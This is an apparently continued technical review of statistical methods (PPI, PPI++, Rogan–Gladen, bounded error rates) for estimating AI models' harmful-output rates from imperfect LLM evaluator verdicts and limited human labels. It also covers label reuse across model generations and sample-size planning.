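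The table shows half-widths of 95% intervals, in percentage points. They are calculated by applying Chen and colleagues' variance formulas to both models, with 200 random labels and 5,000 unlabelled outputs for each.

| Method | Model A (true rate 10%) | Model B (true rate 6%) | Difference (true value 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 4.2 | ± 3.3 | ± 5.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ± 3.9 | ± 5.5 | ± 6.7 |
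| PPI | ± 3.4 | ± 4.6 | ± 5.7 |
| PPI++ | ± 2.8 | ± 2.8 | ± 4.0 |

For Model B, both Rogan–Gladen and PPI do worse than the human labels alone. Only about a third of the flags on its outputs are real violations, so taking the flags at full weight adds more noise than information. PPI++ reduces the weight to about 0.32 and still gains a little. If the evaluator carried no information, the weight would approach zero and PPI++ would fall back on the human labels, which is why it copes better with a low J. Still, the interval for the difference is as wide as the improvement itself, so a developer using PPI++ would detect the improvement only about half the time. (If both models answer the same prompts, an analysis that pairs their outputs may do somewhat better.)

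The two evaluators have almost the same J but are not equally useful. The squared correlation between human labels and verdicts determines the gain from PPI++. It is 0.56 for Model A and 0.28 for Model B, so the 200 labels give about as much precision as 430 labels would alone for Model A, but only about as much as 270 for Model B. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests a rule of thumb that an evaluator is worthwhile if the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. By that standard, the new evaluator is marginal for Model B, even though it catches 95% of harmful outputs.

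### What the efficient influence function adds

PPI++ is the best available method for yes/no verdicts, at least in large samples. Chen and colleagues show this using influence functions. An estimator's influence function describes how much each observation moves the estimate, and that function's variance determines the width of the confidence interval. The valid influence function with the smallest variance is called efficient. Without extra assumptions, no estimator can be more precise in large samples than one with the efficient influence function.

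Chen and colleagues use this function to build an estimator that replaces each verdict with the probability of harm given that verdict. It averages these probabilities over all the outputs, then adds the average remaining error on the calibration set. In the example above, each flagged output counts as 0.73 of a harmful output and each unflagged one as 0.01, and the estimate is again 11.0%. This matches the PPI++ estimate because the two methods are equivalent in large samples when verdicts are yes/no. Maximum likelihood, which finds the violation rate and error rates that best fit all the data, is also equivalent to them in this case.

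The new estimator is more useful when the evaluator gives grades. Suppose an evaluator grades harm from 1 to 5, and the share of truly harmful outputs is close to zero at grades 1 and 2, 30% at grade 3, and nearly 100% at grades 4 and 5. PPI++ treats each step up the scale as adding the same amount to that share, but the new estimator can estimate the share at each grade separately. The developer also doesn't have to choose a threshold.

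Chen and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which an evaluator gave grades from 1 to 3 and the true outcome was continuous. When the average outcome rose by the same amount from each grade to the next, all the corrected methods gave equally wide intervals. When it jumped at the top grade, all of them remained valid, but the versions that estimated each grade separately or fitted a flexible curve gave the narrowest intervals.

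The Rogan–Gladen approach also extends to grades. A table replaces sensitivity and specificity, showing how often the evaluator gives each grade to outputs that humans place in each category, and the correction inverts this table as a matrix. Lee and colleagues simulated an evaluator that underused extreme grades on a six-point scale. Of 1,000 items, 50 belonged in the lowest category. The evaluator put 40 there on average, and the correction raised this to 54. The corrected counts varied more from run to run than the uncorrected ones, about five times as much in one middle category. The correction needs enough human labels in every category, and these will be hard to get for the most severe harms.

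### How the methods compare in tests

Chen and colleagues simulated tests with 2,000 outputs, of which about 20, 100 or 200 had human labels. They varied the true rate from 10% to 90%, and the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity from 0.6 to 0.8. Intervals around the raw rate often missed the true rate, while those from all the corrected methods contained it close to the intended 90% of the time. PPI++ and the influence-function estimator gave almost identical intervals, typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of plain PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

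Rogan–Gladen did especially badly in these simulations because the best evaluator had a J of only 0.6. With Model A's evaluator, whose J is 0.85, the Rogan–Gladen interval is still about 1.4 times as wide as the PPI++ interval. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, plain PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen with any imperfect evaluator.

They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. Each comparison had between 414 and 494 votes, and a random 10% of them served as labels. The two evaluators, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, were weak at this task, with an estimated J between 0.14 and 0.46. Over 1,000 splits, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which made them almost uninformative. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should.

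PPI++ clearly performed best, but the human labels alone might have done just as well. By the standard formula, 41 to 49 labels with a win rate near 50% give a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide. The evaluators' verdicts do not seem to have added any precision. Fiedler makes the related point that when J is low, a developer should often be more cautious about every estimate instead of just switching methods.

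*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) reports a more encouraging result, this time on safety data. The researchers used R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations between users and AI agents in which experts had marked whether the agent's behaviour posed a security risk. The experts found a risk in 52.5% of the conversations, while the evaluator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged about 65.5%. The researchers hid all but 100 expert labels and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. PPI++ intervals contained the true rate as often as they should and were about 16% narrower than intervals from the 100 labels alone. Getting intervals that narrow without the evaluator would have taken about 143 labels.

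Martinon and colleagues work for a consultancy and built the software they tested, but the gain is about what the theory predicts for an evaluator with a correlation of 0.59 with the experts. The more serious limitation is that half the conversations in their test were risky. A correlation that high is harder to achieve when only a few per cent of outputs are harmful, as Model B shows.

PPI++ can also go wrong when labels are very scarce, because the developer has to estimate its weight from the same few labels. Martinon and colleagues recommend having at least 50 labels to use the usual intervals, and using a method based on resampling the data when there are fewer. Arawjo's software pulls the estimated weight towards a more stable value and reports no statistics with fewer than 15 labels.

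Skipping the correction is riskier than choosing the wrong one. Arawjo simulated significance tests on raw evaluator scores and found too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of false positives was highest when the evaluator and the humans agreed almost perfectly. This is probably because even a small systematic bias looks statistically significant when the evaluator has little random error. Developers who validate an evaluator by its agreement with humans, then analyse its scores as if they were human labels, may therefore be most likely to get false positives when that agreement is highest.

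### Testing whether the violation rate is below a limit

Sometimes a developer needs to show that a model's violation rate is below a fixed limit, for example before a release. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that allows for an imperfect evaluator. The test starts by assuming that the violation rate is at or above the limit, and the model passes only if the evidence against that assumption is strong enough. The bar is set so that a model exactly at the limit would pass at most, say, 5% of the time.

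To run the test, the developer first uses the calibration set to estimate the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity. It then uses the same straight-line equation as before to calculate the raw rate the evaluator would give a model exactly at the limit. Finally, it lowers that figure by a safety margin that covers the sampling error in the raw rate, sensitivity and specificity. The model passes if its observed raw rate is below the lowered figure.

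Suppose the limit is 10% and the developer tests Model B with the new evaluator, using 5,000 verdicts and 200 randomly sampled human labels. A model exactly at the limit would have a raw rate of 0.12 + 0.83 × 0.10, or 20.3%. The margin is 3.8 points, so Model B has to score below 16.5%. Its raw rate is 17.0%, so it fails even though its true violation rate is 6%. If the developer knew the evaluator's error rates exactly, the margin would shrink to 0.9 points and the model would pass comfortably. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate the error rates the "Oracle Gap".

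The developer could also run the test with other methods, by checking whether the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is below the limit. For Model B, that upper end would average about 8.8% with the human labels alone and 8.4% with PPI++, so the model would usually pass with either method. Feng and colleagues found much the same in experiments on two sets of toxic comments and a set of responses to potentially harmful requests. Their test kept wrongful passes to about 5% and beat human labels alone only when the evaluator was good. Tests based on PPI were usually more likely to pass a safe model, but none did as well as the ideal version with known error rates.

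Feng and colleagues accept this loss of power because their test makes the evaluator's errors explicit. A developer can see whether missed harms or false alarms are making the margin so wide, and work out how good an evaluator has to be to be worth using. This helps when choosing an evaluator, but PPI++ seems better for the final decision.

The 5% guarantee is also weaker than the abstract of *Noisy but Valid* suggests. The abstract says the limit on wrongful passes holds in finite samples, but the theorem allows an additional error that shrinks only as the numbers of verdicts, harmful labels and harmless labels grow. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare. In the example, only about 12 of Model B's 200 labelled outputs would be harmful, so the true chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model could differ from 5%.

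## Can labels collected on one model be reused for the next?

Labels from an old model can correct a new model's score if the evaluator makes errors at the same rates on both. A developer can check this only by labelling some of the new model's outputs, and even a small difference in error rates can reverse the ranking of the two models. For the same total cost, splitting the labels between the two models seems better than reusing the old ones, although the most direct test measured the accuracy of answers, not harm.

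### What each correction assumes

Lee and colleagues list what must stay the same for each method to work with reused labels. The table applies their comparison to the running example. The old evaluator scores both models with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so it flags 13.5% of Model A's outputs and 10.1% of Model B's. All the human labels come from Model A, and there are enough to ignore sampling error.

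| Method | What has to be the same for both models | Estimate for Model B (true rate 6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | Violation rate | 10.0% |
| Plain PPI | Average difference between human labels and verdicts | 6.6% |
| Conditional estimator | Share of flagged outputs that are harmful, and share of unflagged ones | 7.8% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 6.0% |

The conditional estimator takes the probabilities of harm for flagged and unflagged outputs on Model A and applies them to Model B's verdicts. But 67% of flagged outputs are harmful on Model A and only 53% on Model B, which has fewer real violations and slightly more false alarms. Plain PPI has a similar problem because it subtracts Model A's error of 3.5 points from Model B's raw rate, which is 4.1 points too high. Rogan–Gladen avoids this problem because sensitivity and specificity are defined separately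 for harmful and harmless outputs, so they don't depend on the proportion of each.

Lee and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the true rate was 50% in the test set and ranged from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. Rogan–Gladen was the only method that stayed unbiased. But the simulation assumed that the evaluator's error rates were the same in both sets and did not test that assumption. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that developers usually run the same evaluator with the same prompt on both sets. This justification is weak when the target model is new, because an unchanged evaluator often makes different errors on different models' outputs.

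Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length, style or type of prompt could break the assumption. They suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group, and combining the results. This can work if the developer knows which feature matters. Suppose the evaluator's specificity is 0.96 on short responses and 0.86 on long ones. If 10% of Model A's harmless responses are long, the evaluator's overall specificity on Model A is 0.95. If 60% of Model B's are long, its specificity on Model B is 0.90. Labels on Model A could correct for this difference, but only about 18 of 200 random labels would be on long harmless responses.

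### How large the bias is

When the error rates differ, the developer is putting Model B's raw rate into the Rogan–Gladen formula with Model A's sensitivity and specificity. Writing out the raw rate in terms of Model B's own error rates gives

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\text{raw rate}_B + \text{specificity}_A - 1}{J_A} = \frac{J_B\,\theta_B + \text{specificity}_A - \text{specificity}_B}{J_A}.$$

Subtracting the true rate, $\theta_B$, leaves

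$$\text{bias} = \frac{\theta_B\,(J_B - J_A) + \text{specificity}_A - \text{specificity}_B}{J_A}.$$

Fiedler derives the same formula with "correct" as the positive class.

For example, an evaluator with unchanged weights, prompt and threshold might have a sensitivity of 0.90 on both models, while its specificity falls from 0.95 on Model A to 0.90 on Model B, perhaps because Model B writes in a less familiar style. J then falls from 0.85 to 0.80, and the evaluator flags 14.8% of Model B's outputs. The bias is (0.06 × (−0.05) + 0.05) / 0.85, or 5.5 points, so the developer reports a rate of 11.5% when the true rate is 6%. Model A's corrected rate is 10%, so Model B looks worse even though it is much safer. With Model A's labels, plain PPI and the conditional estimator give similar overestimates of 11.3% and 10.9%.

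The confidence interval does not show that the estimate is wrong. More labels on Model A would only narrow the interval without correcting the estimate. With 5,000 verdicts and unlimited labels on Model A, it would be 11.5% ± 1.2 points.

A smaller fall in specificity, from 0.95 to about 0.91, would hide the whole improvement. An equal change in sensitivity matters much less when harm is rare. If sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.85 with specificity unchanged, the estimate would be only 0.4 points too low. A large fall in sensitivity is more dangerous because it makes the new model look safer than it is. At a sensitivity of 0.50, the developer would report a true rate of 6% as 3.2%.

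A shared correction also cannot fix the order of two models. Applying the same error rates to both makes the specificity terms cancel, which leaves

$$\text{estimated difference} = \frac{\text{raw rate}_B - \text{raw rate}_A}{J_A}.$$

If J is positive, the corrected difference has the same sign as the raw one. So if the evaluator's errors have put the models in the wrong order, the correction keeps that order and widens the apparent gap. In the example, a misleading rise of 1.3 points in the raw rate becomes a rise of 1.5 points.

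### Simulations of diverging error rates

Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracy differed by 5 points. The evaluator's sensitivity equalled its specificity on each model, but its J could differ between the two models.

One set of simulations kept the difference in J between the two models at 0.05 and varied J itself. With a shared Rogan–Gladen correction, the 95% intervals contained the true difference too rarely even at moderate values of J, and coverage worsened as J fell. In the other set, J was 0.3 for one model and up to 0.6 for the other. At the largest gap, the shared correction had more bias and worse coverage than the raw scores.

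PPI++ with labels from each model kept its coverage close to 95% throughout. Rogan–Gladen with separate labels for each model avoided much of the bias, but its estimates could be too variable to compete with PPI++.

Setting sensitivity equal to specificity probably makes these results milder than they would be for rare harms. The bias is then $(\theta_B - \tfrac{1}{2})(J_B - J_A)/J_A$, which is zero at a violation rate of 50% and grows towards either extreme. At a rate of 6%, if an evaluator's J is 0.05 higher on the new model than on the old one, the estimate would be 2.6 percentage points too low when the old J is 0.85. When the old J is 0.3, it would be 7.3 points too low, and therefore negative.

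### A test with two target models

Fiedler then tested the methods on real answers that two target models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to MMLU-Pro questions. Two evaluators, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each question and the target model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The reference labels came from the answer key, so the study measured accuracy rather than safety.

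A random third of the questions formed the calibration set. The shared correction used labels only from Qwen, which represented an existing model. Gemma 3 represented a new model and had no labels. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, half on each model. The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, with 95% intervals in brackets, so +0.048 means Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate.

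| Subject (true difference) | Evaluator | J on Gemma 3 minus J on Qwen | Shared Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (+0.048) | Mistral Large | −0.289 [−0.456, −0.125] | −0.330 [−0.493, −0.194] | +0.149 [+0.059, +0.237] |
| | Gemma 4 31B | −0.347 [−0.505, −0.190] | −0.218 [−0.341, −0.117] | +0.137 [+0.042, +0.224] |
| Maths (+0.003) | Mistral Large | −0.119 [−0.253, +0.016] | −0.089 [−0.156, −0.030] | −0.009 [−0.084, +0.059] |
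| | Gemma 4 31B | −0.030 [−0.140, +0.082] | −0.057 [−0.106, −0.010] | −0.008 [−0.083, +0.060] |
| Engineering (+0.012) | Mistral Large | −0.104 [−0.245, +0.038] | +0.208 [+0.122, +0.319] | +0.044 [−0.049, +0.133] |
| | Gemma 4 31B | −0.062 [−0.176, +0.047] | +0.029 [−0.046, +0.108] | +0.055 [−0.039, +0.148] |
| Law (+0.026) | Mistral Large | −0.042 [−0.152, +0.071] | +0.126 [−0.071, +0.374] | +0.011 [−0.077, +0.103] |
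| | Gemma 4 31B | −0.094 [−0.212, +0.026] | −0.081 [−0.177, +0.011] | +0.010 [−0.076, +0.096] |

In biology, the raw scores and the scores after the shared correction both confidently ranked the wrong model higher, whichever evaluator was used. The raw differences were −0.127 and −0.115, and the correction made the error in the reported gap about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B. With Mistral Large, the corrected estimate of Gemma 3's accuracy was 24%, but its true accuracy was 77%. Most of that error came from a difference in sensitivity, since both evaluators accepted only about 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers, compared with 98% or 99% of Qwen's.

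Part of that gap may arise because the answer key marked an answer correct if its letter was right, while the evaluators had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient. If a model reached the right letter with thin reasoning, an evaluator that rejected the answer would be counted as wrong. A safety evaluator could have the same problem if its prompt and the human reviewers' policy define harm slightly differently, because the two definitions might lead to the same labels on one model's outputs but different labels on another's.

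In biology, PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but estimated its size at about three times the true value. Doubling the number of labels hardly changed the estimates, and three of the four PPI++ intervals across the two label budgets missed the true difference. One possible cause is an unrepresentative calibration set, since both evaluators used the same split and PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions when J is low. On Gemma 3's answers, J was only 0.09 with Mistral Large and 0.18 with Gemma 4 31B. Rogan–Gladen with separate labels for each model did not give a confidently wrong result, but only because its intervals were more than 0.9 wide.

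The maths results are more worrying for a developer because nothing looked wrong. J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction made Qwen look clearly better with both evaluators. With Mistral Large, this correction understated Gemma 3's accuracy by 7.3 points. Fiedler calculates that mismatched error rates account for 5.4 of those points and attributes the rest to sampling error.

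Raw comparisons were sometimes right by luck. In law, Mistral Large's raw scores put the models' accuracy at 72% and 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. The two errors almost cancelled, so the raw difference of +0.025 was almost correct.

A good safety evaluator would probably not produce failures this large. Even the highest J in the study, 0.67, is well below the 0.85 in the running example, and Fiedler chose the two target models because they performed similarly, not because one succeeded the other. But the same mechanism still applies, because it depends only on the error rates. And when violations are rare, a developer comparing two fairly safe models will often be trying to detect a difference as small as those in the study.

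### Why J alone is a poor check

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference in J between models and its confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing labels, but one that includes zero is necessary, not sufficient, for sharing them.

The maths results support that caution, but small samples are only part of the reason. J adds sensitivity and specificity together, so a rise in one can offset a fall in the other, even though the bias formula shows that both changes push the estimate in the same direction. Suppose the old evaluator flags Model B's outputs more readily because of their style, so that its sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and its specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90. J stays at 0.85, but the corrected estimate for a true rate of 6% is 11.9%, which is worse than in the earlier example.

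Something similar happened when Mistral Large judged engineering answers. Its specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's (interval 7 to 25 points), while its sensitivity was about 5 points higher. The difference in J was not clearly distinguishable from zero, and the shared correction estimated a 1.2-point advantage as 21 points.

A developer should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately. In four cases in the study, the shared correction's interval missed the true difference even though the interval for the difference in J included zero. Separate comparisons would have given a warning in two of these cases (maths and engineering with Mistral Large) but not in the other two (maths and law with Gemma 4 31B).

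### Why switching to PPI++ does not help

Since PPI++ did best in these tests, a developer might want to use it with the old model's labels. The estimate for Model B would then be

$$\text{human rate}_A + \lambda \times (\text{raw rate}_B - \text{raw rate}_A).$$

With Model A's labels and plentiful verdicts, the usual weight, λ, is about 0.66. If the evaluator has the same error rates on both models, the raw rate falls from 13.5% to 10.1%, and the estimate is 10% − 0.66 × 3.4 points, or 7.8%. This estimate is too high because the usual weight is suited to cases where labelled and unlabelled outputs have the same violation rate, and here the rate has changed.

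The evaluator shrinks real differences, and the weight λ has to undo this to give the right answer. When error rates are constant, the raw rate changes by J times the change in the violation rate, so λ has to be 1/J. The estimate is then 10% − 3.4%/0.85 = 6%, the same as Rogan–Gladen's. Fiedler shows that the two formulas are algebraically identical when the labels are shared, so PPI++ has the same bias as Rogan–Gladen when the error rates change.

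With shared labels, PPI++ also no longer protects against a poor evaluator. The verdicts are the only information about the new model, so the weight has to grow without limit as J approaches zero, instead of shrinking. The same is true of any method that uses shared error rates to recover the difference between models from their raw rates.

### Why the check needs new labels

A developer cannot tell from the evaluator's verdicts on a new model whether the old error rates still apply. In the example where specificity changes, the evaluator flags 14.8% of Model B's outputs. That figure could result from a violation rate of 11.5% with the old specificity of 0.95, a rate of 6% with a specificity of 0.90, or a rate of 2% with a specificity of about 0.87. Collecting another 50,000 verdicts would make the 14.8% estimate more precise but would not show which combination is correct.

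In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose a routine audit of whether a calibration learned on one model holds for the next. They use labels on one model to predict the reference label from the evaluator's score and, optionally, features such as response length. For each new model, they label a small sample and test whether the average difference between the actual and predicted labels is zero. If the test passes, they reuse the calibration. If it fails, they either recalibrate with labels from the new model or decline to report an absolute score.

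One test of reusing a calibration covered five systems and 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. The calibration from the base system passed the audit for a near-copy, a premium model and a version with a different prompt. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful system, whose actual labels were on average 0.31 lower than predicted. That gap is large (the paper uses 0.72 as an example of a reported score), so it was an easy failure for the audit to catch. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels, so the results don't show that the calibration would transfer with human labels.

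The audit suits this problem better than a comparison of J because it directly tests the error in the average score, but it can still miss errors that matter. With 200 random labels on Model B, and ignoring uncertainty in the old calibration, it would usually detect the fall in specificity from 0.95 to 0.90, because the estimate would be 4.9 points too high and the margin of error about 3.1 points. If the error rates had not changed, the conditional estimate of 7.8% would still be 1.8 points too high, enough to hide nearly half of the real improvement, and the audit would miss this bias about 70% of the time.

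Labelling the new model also removes most of the reason for reusing old labels. Once a developer has 200 labels on Model B, it can use them in PPI++ without assuming anything about Model A. Fiedler suggests that developers can share labels in later evaluations after showing that an evaluator is stable across a particular set of models. That is reasonable for retesting those models, but the set will not include the next generation.

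### Assuming a range of error rates

A developer can assume that the evaluator's error rates on the new model lie within a range, rather than exactly matching the old ones. Suppose the old evaluator's sensitivity on Model B is between 0.85 and 0.95 and its specificity is between 0.88 and 0.96. A raw rate of 14.8% is then compatible with any violation rate from 3.4% to 13.3%. This range includes the true rate of 6%, whereas the exact correction gave 11.5% with a narrow interval. The range is too wide to show that Model B is safer than Model A, but it doesn't suggest that Model B is less safe.

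Epidemiologists use the same approach when they are unsure how accurate a test is. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) derives the narrowest possible bounds on how common a disease is when sensitivity and specificity are known only to lie in some set. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) was written about early COVID-19 data. It treats a test's accuracy as unknown and possibly variable, and recommends starting from restrictions on sensitivity.

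*Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026; later retitled *Boundedly Bad Judges*) combines bounds of this kind with a few human labels on the target model's outputs. The method estimates the model's violation rate and the evaluator's error rates together. It keeps the error rates within the bounds and finds the values that make the observed counts most probable. These counts are the number of labelled outputs in each of four categories (harmful or harmless, flagged or not) and the number of unlabelled outputs the evaluator flags.

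Without bounds, the method performed about as well as PPI++. With correct bounds, it had a smaller average error than PPI++ across a wide range of simulations, especially when labels were scarce, the evaluator was poor or the bounds were tight. In the running example, when the evaluator's specificity on Model B is 0.90, 200 labels alone give a margin of error of 3.3 points, and PPI++ reduces this to 2.8. If the developer knew the evaluator's error rates exactly, 5,000 verdicts alone would reduce it to 1.2. Correct bounds achieve part of this further reduction, and tighter bounds achieve more of it.

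The benefit depends on where the bounds come from. In one experiment, Shen and colleagues estimated an evaluator's error rates on a dataset of offensive comments and used them to bound its error rates on a dataset of toxic comments. The evaluator's sensitivity was 0.948 on the first dataset and 0.939 on the second, and its false-alarm rates were 6.3% and 5.3%. With 50 labels on the second dataset, the method had the smallest error of the practical methods they tried. The experiment shows that bounds can transfer between similar tasks, but it used the same target model and evaluator on both datasets, so it doesn't show whether bounds transfer between model generations.

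Wrong bounds bring back the original problem. In simulations with 50 labels and 10,000 verdicts, tight bounds centred far from the true error rates could make the method less accurate than PPI++, while wider bounds made it more robust. If the developer in the example assumed that specificity on Model B was at least 0.93 when it was really 0.90, the estimate would be close to 9% instead of 6%. The 200 labels would support a lower rate, but the 5,000 verdicts would outweigh them.

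The later version of the method builds its bounds from human labels on the new model's outputs. These bounds are easier to trust, but the developer has to collect those labels. Bounds based on earlier generations would save that work. A developer could set them by looking at how much the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity have varied across several past models and allowing some extra room, especially for specificity. Either rate could still fall outside its range on the new model, so the developer would also need to check the bounds against some new labels.

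## How many human labels are needed, and on which outputs?

A developer without an evaluator needs about 720 human labels on each model to show reliably that Model B is safer than Model A. With the evaluators in the running example, the developer needs about 350 labels on Model A and 540 on Model B. An evaluator will usually reduce the labelling by less than half, and the reduction shrinks as the target model becomes safer. Choosing carefully which outputs to label can, in theory, halve the remaining number, but the estimate then depends more heavily on a few labels that could reveal missed harms.

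### Planning the number of labels

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, plans an evaluation in the way that statisticians plan a clinical trial. The developer first works out how many labels it would need from human reviewers alone, which Kim calls n\*. It then reduces that number according to ρ², the squared correlation between human labels and the evaluator's verdicts. If the evaluator scores N random outputs and reviewers label a random n of them, Kim's variance equation rearranges to

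$$n = \frac{n^*\,(1-\rho^2)}{1-\rho^2\,n^*/N}.$$

As the number of verdicts grows, the number of labels needed, n, falls towards a minimum of n\*(1 − ρ²), where n\* is the number needed from reviewers alone. In one of Kim's examples, n\* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7. With 2,000 verdicts the developer needs 65 labels, and even unlimited verdicts would only reduce this to 60. Extra verdicts save very few labels when the evaluator is weak. If n\* is 100 and ρ² is 0.1, doubling the verdicts from 200 to 400 reduces the labels needed from 95 to 92. At a ρ² of 0.8, the same doubling reduces them from 33 to 25.

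The table applies the formula to the running example. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall in the violation rate from 10% to 6%, at the usual 5% significance level.

| Labels needed | Model A, old evaluator (ρ² = 0.56) | Model B, new evaluator (ρ² = 0.28) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 718 | 718 | 1,436 |
| With verdicts on 5,000 outputs | 346 | 542 | 888 |
| With unlimited verdicts | 318 | 520 | 838 |

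If each output takes two minutes to read, the evaluators would save about 18 of 48 hours of reading. Using the old evaluator on Model B would reduce the number of labels needed from 542 to about 420 if its error rates held there, because it raises fewer false alarms.

The weak point of this plan is ρ², which the developer has to guess or estimate from a pilot study. Kim warns that an overestimate leads to too few labels, and suggests planning with a deliberately low value or trying a range. An overestimate is the more likely mistake for a new model generation, because ρ² falls as violations become rarer, even if the old evaluator's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It is 0.56 at a violation rate of 10%, 0.45 at 6% and 0.13 at 1%. A pilot on the previous, less safe model will therefore overestimate how useful the evaluator will be on the new one.

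### Why an evaluator rarely saves more than half the labels

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on this saving. If the evaluator is no more accurate than the target model, no unbiased correction can do better than doubling the number of human labels and using them alone, however many evaluator verdicts the developer collects.

The theorem concerns yes/no labels on randomly chosen outputs. The target model's score is the share of its outputs that are correct (or, in a safety test, harmless), and the evaluator's agreement rate is how often it agrees with the reviewers. The bound applies when the agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the target model's score.

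In a safety test, the score is one minus the violation rate. An evaluator that called every output harmless would be useless, but its rate of agreement with the reviewers would equal that score. The bound therefore applies to any evaluator that agrees with the reviewers no more often than this useless one. The new evaluator is an example, because it agrees with them on 88% of Model B's outputs, while 94% of those outputs are harmless. Using its verdicts is equivalent to having at most 1.4 times as many human labels, well short of double.

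In the first of the proof's two steps, Dorner and colleagues show that PPI++ is optimal for yes/no verdicts, using the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates. With unlimited verdicts, PPI++ is as precise as using 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many human labels alone, so no unbiased method can exceed that factor.

The second step is to show that ρ² cannot exceed one half. For yes/no verdicts, the proof checks every combination of error rates at which ρ² could reach its maximum. The extension to graded scores contains a shorter argument. Replace each verdict by P, the probability of harm given that verdict, and imagine guessing each label at random with that probability. These guesses disagree with the reviewers at an average rate of 2P(1 − P), and the average squared error of P is half of that. Dorner and colleagues show that if the evaluator's own verdicts are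 no more accurate than the target model, these guesses aren't either, so their disagreement rate is at least the violation rate, θ. The squared correlation is one minus the squared error divided by the variance of the labels, which gives

$$\rho^2 \le 1-\frac{\theta/2}{\theta(1-\theta)} = 1-\frac{1}{2(1-\theta)} \le \frac{1}{2}.$$

The limit is closest to one half when violations are rare and the evaluator catches all of them but raises one false alarm for each violation. An evaluator with perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 0.99 nearly matches this case when the violation rate is 1%. Such an evaluator makes each human label worth just under two labels, even though most developers would be very happy with its accuracy.

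The bound is higher for a more accurate evaluator. If the evaluator makes ε errors for every violation, with ε below 1, the bound rises from 2 to 2/ε. Per 100 of Model A's outputs, there are 10 violations and the old evaluator makes 5.5 errors, so its bound is about 3.6. Its actual factor is 2.3. Because the bound depends on the evaluator's error rate relative to the violation rate, the same evaluator can exceed a factor of 2 on one model but not on a safer one. At a violation rate of 1%, it would have to agree with the reviewers more than 99% of the time to exceed 2. Evaluators are most helpful on deliberately adversarial tests, where violations are common.

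Dorner and colleagues also measured the factor on real data, though on knowledge and preference tests rather than safety. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, three models acted as evaluators, using their own answers as the answer key. The factor stayed below two except when they judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. It also stayed below two when GPT-4 judged six chatbots on MT-Bench, a test of how well models follow instructions. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the factor was below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

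Using the evaluator's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts helped in every case tested. With Llama-3.1-405B as the evaluator, however, the factor was still below two for stronger and slightly weaker target models. It rose slightly above two for a model five points less accurate. These results suggest that the bound is a fair guide even when its assumption fails modestly.

### When human labels alone do better

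The bound limits how much an evaluator can help, and the Rogan–Gladen correction can make the estimate worse than one from human labels alone. Under the condition Lee and colleagues derived, if the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity are equal and below about 85%, the corrected estimate is worse at every violation rate, even with unlimited verdicts. If both are 90%, the corrected estimate is better only for violation rates between 17% and 83%, and most safety tests of a finished model fall outside that range.

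GPT-4.1-mini qualified as worth using on AlpacaEval, but neither it nor any other evaluator qualified on Chatbot Arena. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the task, since an evaluator makes fewer errors when the better response is easier to recognise. A developer therefore cannot assume that an evaluator worth using on one test will be worth using on another.

Lee and colleagues also ranked the six Chatbot Arena models by their estimated win rates, and the results show that correcting scores with too few labels can make a ranking worse. With Gemini 3 Flash as the evaluator, the raw scores never gave the right order, and the corrected scores did so in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores gave the right order in 86% of splits and the corrected scores in only 46%. GPT-4.1's errors had barely affected the order, so the correction mostly added noise. When 40% of the votes were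 used as labels instead of 10%, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too, with the right order in 75% of splits compared with 61% for the raw scores.

Even a good evaluator can need correction. The raw scores ranked the chatbots correctly only because GPT-4.1's errors happened not to change the order, and the developer would need human labels to find that out.

### Dividing labels between harmful and harmless outputs

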